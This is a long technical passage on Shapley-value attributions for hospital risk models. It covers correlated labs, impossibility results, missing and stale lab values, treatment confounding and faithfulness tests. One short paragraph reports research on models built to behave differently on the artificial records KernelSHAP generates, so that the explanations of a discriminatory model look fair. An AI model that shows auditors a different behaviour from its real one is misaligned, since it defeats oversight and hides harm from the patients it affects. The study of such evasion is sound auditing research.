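All three formulas give the same prediction for every real patient, but their interventional attributions are completely different. In the last row, the chart would show haemoglobin greatly raising the patient's predicted risk and haematocrit greatly lowering it, though both results reflect the same anaemia. The 9 is the model's output for a patient with a very low haemoglobin and a normal haematocrit. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland objected to this kind of calculation because running the model where there are no data can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features.

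Chance in training may determine which of the formulas a hospital ends up with. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that when two correlated features are interchangeable, retraining with a different random seed reverses their ranking half the time. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They rank features for whole models rather than individual patients, and the preprint needs checking because it misstates an earlier theorem it comments on. But the table shows the same mechanism. If two labs carry the same information, the data can't determine which of them the model should use.

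When a model uses features calculated from other features, impossible combinations of values are almost unavoidable. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with two inputs and their product. If the software redraws the product but keeps the two inputs, the product no longer matches them. A clinical model might use both the latest respiratory rate and the highest of the past 24 hours, and the software would then create patients whose latest rate is above their highest. Somebody could also exploit this weakness to hide discrimination. Kumar and colleagues describe models that researchers built to discriminate on a protected characteristic in realistic records but behave differently on the artificial records that KernelSHAP generates, so that the explanations looked fair.

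### True to the model or true to the data

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the best argument for the interventional rule. It distinguishes the patient's actual creatinine from the number that enters the algorithm. Creatinine and urea rise together in the body because the kidneys clear both, but software can change one number and leave the other as it is. The inputs cause the output, so measuring what each input does requires no further causal knowledge. To measure an input's effect, one sets it to the patient's value and lets the others vary as they normally do. Restricting the others to values that usually accompany that value would mix their effects with the input's own.

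Janzing and colleagues' simplest example has two yes-or-no features that always agree and a model that returns the first one. The conditional rule gives the second feature an attribution of plus or minus one quarter, although the model ignores it. This is mathematically consistent with the dummy property, because the property applies to v, and under the conditional rule v changes when the second feature becomes known. But Janzing and colleagues reply that people care about whether the model uses the feature.

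They also ran experiments with linear models, on simulated data and on smartphone measurements of human activity, and found larger errors under the conditional rule. This adds little to the argument because they defined each feature's true contribution as its weight times its distance from the average, which is the interventional answer for a linear model.

The case for the conditional rule is that attributions should depend on how the model behaves for patients who could exist. In the haemoglobin example, the rule gives the same explanation for three models that make the same predictions for every real patient. It can also reveal indirect influence. If a developer removes ethnicity from a model but keeps features that correlate with it, the conditional attribution to ethnicity may still be nonzero, while the interventional one is zero by construction. Chen and colleagues see this as a way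 to detect bias, though they add that a simple correlation analysis could also find these features.

Chen and colleagues argue that neither rule is right in general, and they tested each on a task that suits it. For a loan model, they ranked each applicant's features by attribution, then replaced up to ten of them with average values, one at a time, to see how fast the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because the conditional ranking placed some features that the model hardly used near the top. The other task was to find genes that influence the response to a drug. They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because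 it gave credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped.

Chen and colleagues distinguish attributions that are "true to the model", which are needed to explain a bank's decision, from those that are "true to the data", which are needed to look for genes. They consider the first kind better for most uses of explanations. A deterioration alert is harder to classify because the doctor on call wants to know both why the score crossed the threshold and what is wrong with the patient. To check a suspicious value, she needs the interventional rule, because the conditional rule can give a large attribution to a lab result that has no effect on the score. When she is thinking about the patient, the conditional rule may be closer to how she reasons, because it shares credit between creatinine and urea, but its attributions describe patients with similar results as well as the alert.

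The conditional rule is also much harder to compute. It requires estimating how the unknown labs are distributed for every possible group of known ones. In the gene study, Chen and colleagues assumed a normal distribution and sampled the groups, but the estimate still took six hours on a laptop. Any error in the estimated distribution becomes an error in the attribution, even if the risk model is perfectly understood.

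### Formal limits and the replies to them

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the rules a "catch-22" and conclude that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of feature importance. One of their arguments concerns duplicates. In the two-lab example, lactate got 1.5 and creatinine 0.9. Suppose the record also contains the creatinine in a second unit, as some merged hospital databases might, and the four outputs stay the same. Under the conditional rule, knowing either copy reveals the other, so the second to arrive adds nothing. The calculation becomes:

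lactate: 1/3 × 1.2 + 2/3 × 1.8 = 1.6

each copy of creatinine: 1/3 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 1.2 = 0.4

Lactate's bar was 1.67 times as long as creatinine's and is now four times as long as the bar for each copy of creatinine. The two copies add up to 0.8, compared with the original 0.9. These attributions changed even though each patient's predicted risk and the information about them stayed the same.

Chen and colleagues reply that having two rules is not a critical flaw, because each is meaningful in the right application. This answers the complaint that the rules disagree, but not the duplicate problem in the conditional rule or the problem of impossible patients in the interventional one. Chen and colleagues themselves say that attributions work best when the features are independent.

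Attributions can be hard to interpret even when features are independent. Kumar and colleagues also consider a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. Every feature then gets an equal share of the output, however extreme its value. With a lactate of 3 and a creatinine of 0.5, for example, the output is 1.5 and each lab gets 0.75. A doctor who sees two equal bars would not guess that the lactate is six times as far from average as the creatinine. One could still defend the equal split, because resetting either lab to its average would bring the output to zero.

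*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit on what an attribution can show about a changed result. The limit applies to methods that are both linear and complete (also called efficient), including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

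Suppose, for simplicity, that a model uses only creatinine and outputs −3.0 at the reference value of 1.0 mg/dL and −2.4 at the patient's value of 1.9. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference, 0.6. At 2.3 mg/dL, one version of the model might output −2.0 and another −2.8. Both versions give the patient's creatinine the same attribution, so the doctor can't tell from the bar whether a repeat test of 2.3 would raise or lower the score.

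The theorem extends this to models with many features. Someone looks at an attribution and guesses which of two behaviours the model shows near the patient's value, such as rising or falling. Sensitivity is the chance of recognising the first behaviour, and specificity the chance of recognising the second, each for the model that is hardest to judge. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

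which is no better than tossing a coin. For any local behaviour and any attribution, they can construct a model that has both, by bending its curve outside the neighbourhood of the patient until the average over the reference population comes out as required.

The proof assumes that the feature is continuous near the patient's value and that the reference population includes values outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models is flexible enough to contain the bent curves. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition, but linear models do not, and the sign of a linear model's weight shows whether raising the feature raises or lowers the prediction. Boosted trees also fall outside the assumption because they produce steps instead of slopes, although small steps could easily imitate the two creatinine curves. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to carry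 over to inputs with more than a few distinct values, such as the ten bands that Du and colleagues use for lab results. The theorem covers only interventional SHAP; Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional rule but leave it to future work.

Hospitals may not be using the hardest possible models. Training might produce smooth, simple ones for which a positive bar usually does mean a rising output, and Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theorem can't rule this out. They offer two pieces of evidence against relying on it. First, for a family of very simple one-variable curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the curve at least a quarter of the time. Second, they trained small neural networks on five public datasets, including credit approvals and the ages of shellfish. When they varied one feature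 at a time by up to 10% of its range, SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the effect little better than chance in almost all cases. LIME and plain gradients, which use only the model's behaviour near the case, sometimes did much better. None of the datasets held hospital records, so the size of the problem for clinical risk models is still unknown.

An attribution compares the patient with a reference and was never meant to predict the effect of a change, but people do use it that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. A value near zero can also arise when opposing effects cancel out.

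Their solution is to run the model again with changed inputs. They calculate that, if the output never changes faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false positives. For a single lab, their formula gives 92% sensitivity after five runs. For correlated labs, the person choosing the inputs still has to keep them realistic, because raising the haemoglobin without changing the haematocrit would create another impossible patient.

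*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) shows that a feature can get a large Shapley value even when it is irrelevant to the prediction. A minimal rule is a set of the patient's values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are, and from which no value can be dropped. Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature irrelevant if it appears in none of these rules. In their example, a decision tree with four yes-or-no features, the only minimal rule uses three of them, but the fourth gets the largest Shapley value, ignoring the sign. All combinations of inputs are equally likely in this example, so correlation plays no part and it makes no difference how unknown features are handled.

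A smaller invented case shows how this can happen. A model raises an alarm if a patient's lactate is high, unless the patient has had a recent seizure, which can raise lactate for a short time. Half of all patients have a high lactate and half, independently, have had a recent seizure. Suppose we want to explain the prediction for a patient with a normal lactate and no seizure. Her normal lactate rules out an alarm, so whether she had a seizure makes no difference. But if her lactate were unknown, learning that she had no seizure would raise the chance of an alarm from 1/4 to 1/2. The Shapley value for the absence of a seizure is the average of this 1/4 increase and the zero effect when her lactate is known, which is +1/8. The value for lactate is −3/8.

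*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of exactly zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are yes-or-no functions in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one. The second paper leaves open how common such functions are.

Whether the results count as errors depends on what one wants from an attribution. The +1/8 correctly describes an average over states of knowledge, including some in which the lactate is missing, but it is a poor answer for a doctor who already has the lactate result. The definition of relevance also fits an alert better than a score, because a few values may be enough to guarantee that an alert is on or off, whereas guaranteeing a risk of exactly 9% would usually take nearly every feature the model uses.

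### Grouping labs and reporting both rules

One remedy is to treat correlated labs as a single feature, so that the software reveals or hides them together. In the urea example, a kidney group of creatinine and urea gets 2 for the first patient and 0 for the second under either rule. A group of haemoglobin and haematocrit gets 3 from all three formulas. Grouping the two copies of creatinine restores the original attributions of 1.5 for lactate and 0.9 for creatinine, whereas adding the copies' separate attributions would have given creatinine 0.8.

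Grouping also reduces the number of impossible patients, if the software takes all the values in a group from the same person. Sorting 97 features into 12 groups also shrinks the calculation to 4,096 combinations, few enough to use the exact formula.

Correlations between groups remain. Lactate and creatinine often rise together when the circulation fails. If their correlation were 0.5 and a patient had both at 2, a model that uses only creatinine would still give lactate a conditional attribution of 0.5, and the kidney group would get 1.5. A developer could merge the groups, but the chart would then have a single bar for overall severity of illness.

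Someone also has to choose the groups. Laboratory panels are convenient, but a full blood count combines haemoglobin with white cells and platelets, which can change for unrelated reasons. Sorting by organ system is closer to how doctors think, but a raised bilirubin can come from the liver or from the breakdown of red cells. The choice of groups affects the bars, just as the choice of features did in the survey data. A group can hide opposite effects. If urea adds 1.0 and creatinine subtracts 0.9, the kidney bar shows 0.1, and the doctor misses the mismatch that might have pointed to a bleed. Listing the individual results under each bar would help, and she needs them anyway to spot a mistyped value. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove their theorem for sets of features, so grouping doesn't avoid it.

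Caraker and colleagues instead propose averaging the attributions over 25 or more separately trained models and reporting interchangeable features as tied, so that the chart doesn't reflect one model's arbitrary weighting of them. These averages describe what models trained on the same data have in common, which may not match the model that produced the alert.

Developers can also address correlation before training. Chen and colleagues repeated their gene experiment with a type of linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. The interventional rule then recovered more of the true genes than with the sparse model, and fitting the model took seconds. They also suggest rebuilding models around independent factors. In the urea example, the sum and the difference of the two standardised labs are independent. Creatinine is half the sum of these two factors, so the first patient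 gets 2 for the sum and 0 for the difference, and the second gets +1 and −1. Both rules give these attributions, but few clinicians are used to reading "creatinine minus urea".

Calculating attributions under both rules takes more computation but helps identify the labs for which correlation matters. If creatinine gets about the same attribution under both, the choice of rule hardly matters for it. If urea gets 0 under one rule and 0.8 under the other, the model doesn't use urea directly, and the 0.8 comes from labs that vary with it. Agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations use the same model and population, and both can be wrong about how the output responds to a change. There are also more than two rules to choose from. Sarpong and Commey mention a catalogue of four definitions and a hybrid that overwrites inputs but keeps only realistic combinations.

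Two sets of bars would be too much for a doctor who has only a few minutes. The comparison belongs in the developer's pre-release tests and in the documentation the hospital receives. For the bedside chart, applying the interventional rule to sensible groups of results is more defensible, because the doctor will read the bars as reasons for the alert. The label should name the rule as well as the reference. Without the rule, she can't tell whether a missing bar for urea means that the result is unimportant or only that the model got the same information from creatinine.

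## What a lab value in the record stands for

An attribution can describe the model correctly, with its reference and rule clearly labelled, and still mislead the doctor about the patient. The number the model receives from the record reflects the patient's body, somebody's decision to order the test, and any treatment the patient had already received. A bar labelled "lactate" can combine all three.

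### The decision to test

A doctor who orders a lactate test usually suspects poor circulation, so the order itself is evidence of how ill the patient looked. More generally, whether and when someone orders a test carries information about the patient, whatever the result. This is called informative missingness.

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) used the records of 669,452 patients seen at two large Boston hospitals over one year to examine how well each of 272 lab tests predicted whether a patient was alive three years later. It first considered only whether a patient had each test on record, not the result. After adjustment for age, sex and race, having the test was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). For 211 of these, tested patients were more likely to have died. For the other 22, they were more likely to have survived. These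 22 included cholesterol tests and a prostate cancer marker, which doctors at these hospitals typically order at routine check-ups.

They then compared each test's results with its timing, meaning the hour and day of the order and the time since the previous test of the same kind. They could fit these models for 210 tests. For 36 of them, neither the results nor the timing helped predict survival. For 118 of the other 174 (68%), including creatinine and urea, timing predicted survival better than the results did. Lactate was one of the exceptions.

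This can happen with the white blood cell count. Patients with a normal count from a sample ordered at four in the morning were less likely to survive (85.4%) than patients with an abnormally low count (93.0%) or a high one (91.4%) at four in the afternoon. Doctors seldom order blood tests at night for people who are well. Survival was also low, at 78.9%, among patients whose normal count came less than a day after their previous count.

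These figures probably overstate the effect for a ward alert. Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models with one test each, and their patients included many outpatients, so a night-time sample was partly a sign that the patient was in hospital. That explained some of the pattern but not all of it. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* points out that ward staff routinely take blood early in the morning to have results ready for the doctors' round. The hour of a sample is therefore less informative on a ward, but a repeat lactate after two hours is still a sign that someone is worried.

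### A lactate that nobody measured

Many models need a number for every feature, so the software has to put something in the gaps. Suppose nobody has measured a patient's lactate, and the software fills in a normal value of 1.2 mmol/L. The model adds 0.5 to the log-odds for each mmol/L, and the chart's reference is 1.8, the mean of the measured results in the population. The attribution is:

0.5 × (1.2 − 1.8) = −0.3

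The chart therefore shows lactate lowering the patient's risk, even though nobody ran the test. The bar is faithful to the model, which did receive 1.2 and whose output is 0.3 lower than it would be with 1.8. But a doctor could easily mistake the bar for a normal result and decide she doesn't need to order a lactate.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a model to predict death in patients with pneumonia. For most patients, urea was recorded as 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. The model assigned these patients a lower risk. For heart rate, 91% of the values were 0, and none were between 40 and 120 beats a minute, a range that includes nearly every healthy adult.

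The lower risk may well be correct. If doctors skipped the test because the patients looked well, those patients probably were less ill. But the bar shouldn't be read as a lab finding, because nothing was measured. A doctor who thinks a patient looks well, and then sees an unmeasured lactate lowering the score, may be counting the same clinical impression twice.

Developers have several ways to handle the gap, and each produces a different chart for the same patient:

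| Handling of the missing lactate | Lactate bar | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a normal value, 1.2 | −0.3 | The developer's choice of 1.2 |
| Fill in the mean, 1.8 | 0 | None |
| Estimate it from other results, here as 2.6 | +0.4 | The patient's other results |
| Fill in the mean and add an indicator | 0, plus −0.1 for "not measured" | How untested patients fared in the training data |
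| Use a tree with a branch for gaps | −0.16 | The branch chosen for gaps in training |

*Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) proves that in a linear model with one feature, a missing value filled in with the mean gets a Shapley value of exactly zero. If the mean lactate is 1.8, a measured lactate of 1.8 also gets zero, so the doctor can't tell from the Shapley value whether the result was average or missing.

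Estimating the lactate from other measurements, such as the creatinine and the respiratory rate, may give a more realistic value, but the lactate bar then represents evidence that came from those measurements. The bar also doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. If plausible lactate values for this patient run from 1.0 to 3.0, the bar could be anywhere from −0.4 to +0.6.

A missingness indicator is an extra yes-or-no feature that records whether the test has a result. Suppose three quarters of patients have no lactate, and the model subtracts 0.4 for them. The average contribution is then −0.3, so an untested patient gets −0.1 and a tested patient gets +0.3 before the result is counted. How the attribution is split between the decision to test and the result depends on the value used to fill the gaps. If the developer fills them with 1.2 instead and retrains a plain logistic regression,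 every prediction stays the same, but the average lactate input drops to 1.35. Measured against that average, the untested patient's two bars become −0.075 and −0.025. They still add up to −0.1, so a single bar labelled "lactate, not measured" is safer than two.

Some tree models need no filler. Random forests and XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, can build missing values into their trees' rules, as *Machine learning prediction of breast cancer local recurrence localization, and distant metastasis* describes. At each split on lactate, XGBoost's training algorithm chooses a branch for patients without a result. Suppose one tree adds 0.6 for a lactate above 2.0 and subtracts 0.2 otherwise, and patients with no lactate go down the lower branch. If a fifth of all patients take the upper branch, the tree's average output is −0.04. Lactate's attribution for a patient with no result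 is then −0.16, the same as for a patient with a normal result. Another tree may send patients with no result down the upper branch, so their total attribution over many trees may not match that of any real lactate value.

Vo and colleagues found that attributions for missing values can be large. They deleted 40% of the values in a dataset of Californian house prices at random, so that whether a value was missing carried no information about the price. XGBoost still gave missing incomes attributions as high as about 1.6, and missing locations attributions as low as about −1.2. Their comparison with filled-in data used a linear model instead of XGBoost, so the type of model accounts for some of the difference. But the results are a reason to check how a tree model handles missing values before showing its attributions to anyone.

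### How much the filler matters in practice

Indicators can make a model much more accurate. *Missingness-aware machine learning using routine laboratory data for distinguishing hepatitis from cirrhosis* tested three models with and without them. Given one patient with each disease, the model that gained most ranked the two correctly 84% of the time with indicators and 74% without. One of the most useful indicators recorded whether the patient had a result for alpha-fetoprotein, a marker of liver cancer. Doctors presumably order that test when they already suspect advanced disease. If so, the model is partly predicting what they already suspect, which is of little use to them.

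A feature can also rank high when many patients have no result for it. In a study of joint replacement, *Evaluating the methodological suitability of partial dependence plots and Shapley additive explanations*, 44.9% of patients had no value for the blood protein albumin, yet it ranked fifth of 20 features. HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, ranked 13th although 90.2% had no value. The software replaced missing values with the median. Tree-based models can single out patients whose albumin is exactly the median, so the median can serve as a sign that the result was missing. That was probably not the main reason for the rankings here, because replacing the median with varied estimates, which would hide which values were missing, reduced accuracy only slightly.

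Other studies found fairly stable feature rankings. *ITU-DESC* (2026), which predicts dementia risk in UK Biobank participants, compared filling in missing values at random with using tree models that handle missing values themselves. The same six features ranked highest with both methods, and the largest change was in length of mobile phone use, which fell from 25th to 34th of 38. UK Biobank measures volunteers according to a protocol, so its missing values depend much less on what a doctor suspects than those in hospital records do. In COVID-19 patients, *Mission imputable* found that filling in missing values left the ranking for diagnosis unchanged but shifted the ranking for deterioration.

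Filling in missing values can distort a model's explanations even when its predictions remain accurate. In Vo and colleagues' housing data with 60% of values missing, filling in the mean gave more accurate predictions than a method that estimated each value from the others. But its Shapley values were further from those for the complete data, with a mean squared error of 0.134 compared with 0.090. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, removed 40% of the values from data on wine quality. Filling in the mean had only a modest effect on accuracy but made alcohol, the most important feature, look far less important. In their simulations, filling each gap only once also made the confidence intervals for SHAP importance too narrow. They recommend filling in the data many times with different plausible values and pooling the results.

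Most of this evidence concerns feature rankings for whole models, which average over many patients who do have results. For a single patient without a lactate result, lactate's bar in the attribution chart depends entirely on how the software handles the missing value.

### When treatment has already changed the outcome

In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that said asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues explain that this pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients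 home without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues later used data from 14,199 of the patients to train a model that adds up one curve per feature and terms for a few combinations of features. It was at least as accurate as the opaque methods they compared it with, and it also showed asthma as protective. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared protective too, possibly for the same reason. Because each curve is separate, an expert can delete or redraw it.

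A faithful attribution for a patient with asthma would have shown a negative bar for asthma. That helps a developer looking for such patterns, but it is dangerous for a doctor deciding whether to admit the patient. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called the original model correct for actuarial use but said it needed repair before anyone used it for treatment decisions. The model predicts what will happen under usual care, which is what an insurer wants to know, but a doctor is still deciding what care to give.

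The same can happen with a lab result. Suppose that 5% of patients with a normal potassium die, and that 10% of those with a dangerously low potassium of 2.6 mmol/L would die without treatment. The hospital replaces the potassium at once and puts these patients on a heart monitor, and only 4% die. A model trained on these records predicts a 4% risk of death for such patients. In log-odds, the low potassium gets an attribution of about −0.23, and a doctor who reads this as meaning that low potassium lowers the risk of death might conclude that replacement can wait.

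If a drip raises a patient's potassium from 2.6 to 4.1 overnight, a model that uses only the latest value treats the patient like anyone else with a potassium of 4.1. The attribution for potassium is then close to zero, even if the diarrhoea that caused the loss continues and the level is about to fall again. The model can distinguish this patient from one whose potassium was normal all along only if its features include the earlier result or the treatment.

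### Why a positive bar is no reason to correct the lab

A risk model is built only to predict, so its features can include consequences of the disease and signs that a doctor was worried. A causal explanation is meant to show what would happen to the patient if someone intervened. Lowering the surgical patient's lactate without restoring her circulation would lower her risk score but leave her in the same danger.

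Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, demonstrate the difference with simulated patients, for whom they knew every cause. They trained boosted trees on 20,000 hospital patients to predict kidney disease from smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescriptions. The model was accurate and well calibrated, but its SHAP values would mislead anyone who read them as causes:

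- Insulin ranked first, although it had no effect on kidney disease in the simulation. Diabetes caused both the disease and the prescriptions, and the model had no feature for diabetes.
- Older age lowered the predicted risk, although it raised the true risk. Age and kidney disease both brought people into hospital, so young inpatients were more likely to be there because of their kidneys.
- Smoking ranked last, although it was a cause. It acted by raising blood pressure, which the model already had.

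Each attribution correctly described a pattern in the data. But a doctor who stopped the insulin because of its large attribution would not help the patient's kidneys and would probably cause harm. Carriero and colleagues note that people make the same mistake with the weights of an ordinary regression, so the problem is not specific to SHAP.

The mistake is easy to spot when the feature is the timing of a test. Agniel and colleagues remark that no clinician would delay ordering a test to improve a patient's chance of survival. The mistake is more tempting with lab values, because doctors do correct some of them. Even researchers use causal language for attributions. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi, 2026) set out to identify "modifiable" determinants of remission in 233 patients. HbA1c and the use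 of diabetes tablets ranked among the top features by SHAP value. But the study defined remission as an HbA1c below 6.5% for at least three months without any glucose-lowering drugs, so these features partly restate the outcome. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't establish causes.

Anyone claiming that correcting low potassium prevents deaths has to specify the treatment, the alternative, the patients and the follow-up period. A randomised trial gives the best evidence because chance decides who gets the treatment. Researchers using hospital records must find treated and untreated patients who are otherwise comparable, which requires data on whatever influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome. They must also start follow-up at the same point for both groups. If they define the treated group as everyone who receives potassium within 12 hours, a patient who dies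 in the third hour while waiting for the drip counts as untreated, which makes the drip look more effective than it is. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* calls this immortal time bias, because patients in the treated group had to survive long enough to get the treatment.

Even a careful analysis of this kind would not justify interpreting every variable in the chart causally. Carriero and colleagues point out that the necessary assumptions usually hold for at most one variable in a model, typically the treatment under study.

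### Old results and results from other laboratories

Models that recalculate a score every few minutes often reuse the latest lab result until a new one arrives. The surgical patient's lactate of 3.4 at four in the morning gets +0.8 in the model that adds 0.5 per mmol/L. If fluids bring her lactate down to 1.4 by noon but nobody repeats the test, the chart still shows +0.8, although the current value would give −0.2. An outdated normal result is more dangerous, because a normal creatinine from admission can keep a reassuring bar on the screen while the kidneys fail. A trend feature would also show no change. Printing the sample time beside each value would help the doctor judge how far to trust the bar.

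The age of a result is informative too. In Agniel and colleagues' comparison of 210 tests, the time between two tests was the best single predictor of survival for 76 tests, while the result itself was best for 56. A developer can add "hours since last lactate" as a feature, but its bar would mostly reflect how concerned the staff were.

A lab result can be missing from the record even when the test was run. Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*, warn that one institution's record may lack what happened at another. If a smaller hospital measures a patient's lactate, finds it high and transfers him for that reason, the receiving hospital's software may treat the lactate as unmeasured and lower his risk score.

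Even when the result is there, laboratories may record it differently. Some report urea by the weight of its nitrogen and others by the weight of the whole molecule, and both may use mg/dL. A nitrogen value of 20, at the top of the normal range, is about 43 when the whole molecule is weighed. Caruana and colleagues describe nitrogen values above 30 as a possible sign of kidney damage, heart failure or bleeding. If a hospital sends whole-molecule values to a model that expects nitrogen, the attributions show urea raising the predicted risk of healthy patients, and a value such as 43 doesn't look like an error.

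Differences between analysers are harder to notice. Suppose a hospital's analyser reads creatinine 0.2 mg/dL higher than those in the training data, and the model adds 0.8 to the log-odds for each mg/dL. Every patient's log-odds are then 0.16 too high. If the hospital uses its own patients as the reference, their average creatinine is also 0.2 mg/dL higher, so the error cancels out of the bars on every patient's chart but remains in the score.

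Merging lab codes can also hide differences in how doctors use a test. The Boston hospitals recorded potassium under two codes. For one, the timing of the test predicted survival better than the result did, while for the other the result alone was the better predictor. Doctors probably order the two measurements in different situations. Cleaning the data also loses information. To build a tumour registry, *Generalizable EHR-R-REDCap pipeline for a national multi-institutional rare tumor patient registry* remapped lab subtypes to common categories and removed entries such as "refused" and "canceled", so a patient who refused a test looks the same as one whose doctor saw no need for it.

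Some hospitals never record a particular test, so the developer has to fill in a value for every patient there. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) reports that filling in missing values before calculating Shapley values made the mean squared error of the Shapley values up to 3.1 times as large as with methods that leave the gaps unfilled.

### When testing practice changes after deployment

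A model that relies on who gets tested depends on doctors continuing to test the same kinds of patients. In the indicator example, having a lactate on record added 0.3 compared with the average patient, because doctors used to order the test when they were worried. If the hospital then introduces a sepsis protocol that requires a lactate for everyone with a fever, many tested patients will be only mildly ill, but the model will still raise their scores for having been tested. Those scores will be too high, even though the bar for "lactate measured" still describes the model correctly. If the hospital updates the reference population once nearly everyone has a lactate, the bar will shrink towards zero, but the scores will stay too high.

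An alert can change who gets tested. A doctor who orders a lactate because an alert put the patient's risk at 9% changes the indicator from "not measured" to "measured", which adds 0.4 to the log-odds. Even if the patient hasn't changed and the result is exactly average, the next score is about 13%. The rise comes entirely from the doctor's decision to order the test. If the chart combines the indicator and the result in one bar for lactate, she may think the test has confirmed her suspicion.

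Agniel and colleagues advise that models using such information be updated as practice changes. A hospital can look for these changes by tracking how many patients get each test, and how soon after an alert. If the share with a lactate test rises from a quarter to three quarters within a year, the indicator no longer means what it did in the training data, even if every analyser is working perfectly.

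## Testing whether attributions describe the model

For a large model, nobody knows the correct attribution for a lactate result, so researchers can't check it the way they check a prediction against what later happens to the patient. They instead test whether attributions are faithful to the model by changing the patient's record, the model or the random draws in the calculation, and checking whether the results respond as they should.

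Checking that the bars add up is not enough to show that they describe the model. *Explainability in action*, a comparison of five methods on tabular healthcare data, reports a perfect fidelity score of 1.000 for SHAP on every dataset. The study explains that this score follows from how TreeSHAP works, since its attributions always add up to the model's output. In the two-lab example, a program that assigned the whole 2.4 to potassium would also match the output exactly.

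### Deleting the highest-ranked inputs

A widely used test replaces a patient's values with reference values one at a time, starting with the value that has the longest bar, and reruns the model after each replacement. If the attribution is faithful, the predicted risk should fall quickly. For the surgical patient, suppose the model adds the contributions on her chart, which are 0.9 for lactate, 0.6 for creatinine, 0.4 for respiratory rate and 0.1 for everything else.

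| Values replaced | Log-odds | Risk | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.33 | 8.9% | 0 |
| Lactate | −3.23 | 3.8% | 5.1 |
| Lactate and creatinine | −3.83 | 2.1% | 6.7 |
| Lactate, creatinine and respiratory rate | −4.23 | 1.4% | 7.4 |

Plotting the risk against the number of replacements gives a deletion curve. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) summarises it as the average drop:

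AOPC = (1/K) × Σ [ f(x) − f(x₍ₖ₎) ]

Here f(x) is the original risk, x₍ₖ₎ is the record after k replacements, and the sum runs over k from 1 to K. With three replacements, the AOPC is 6.4 points. Listing the same three features in reverse order would score 5.2, and a random order would score 5.8 on average. The AOPC is therefore hard to interpret without a random ranking for comparison, since even the worst order scores most of the 6.4 points.

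The test checks only the order of the bars. If the chart showed 9.0 for lactate instead of 0.9, the curve would be the same. Like occlusion, it also works poorly when either of two high results is enough to raise the output. Replacing the first doesn't change the output, so the curve starts flat even when the attribution is correct.

The replacement value can favour one method over another. A test that inserts population medians favours a method that used those medians as its reference. Occlusion also has an advantage, because it chooses its top feature by running the first step of the test. Different versions of the test can also rank the same method very differently. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), a computer-vision benchmark of 17 methods, occlusion ranked second on one measure of faithfulness and 16th on another.

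### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two related measures split the features into a top group and the rest. Comprehensiveness is how far the prediction falls when the software removes the top group. Sufficiency is how far it falls when the software keeps only the top group, so a low value is good. If lactate and creatinine are the surgical patient's top group, removing them lowers her risk from 8.9% to 2.1%, a comprehensiveness of 6.7 points. Keeping only those two lowers it to 5.6%, a sufficiency of 3.3 points.

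Fan and colleagues used both measures to compare six attribution methods on MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. The models used diagnosis codes and lab results to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The team trained three neural networks for each task. StageNet is a recurrent network, which reads the record step by step. The Transformer relies on attention, weights computed for each record that determine how much the network draws on each part of it. StageAttn is StageNet with an added attention layer. The team applied the attribution methods to about 1,000 randomly chosen cases for each of the nine combinations of task and model.

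They tested Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and LIME, along with three methods designed for neural networks. DeepLIFT compares the activity inside the network with its activity for a reference input. GIM adjusts the gradients to suit networks with attention. Chefer weights the attention maps by their gradients, so it works only on the six combinations that have attention. The score was comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency). The table shows how often each method beat three of the others.

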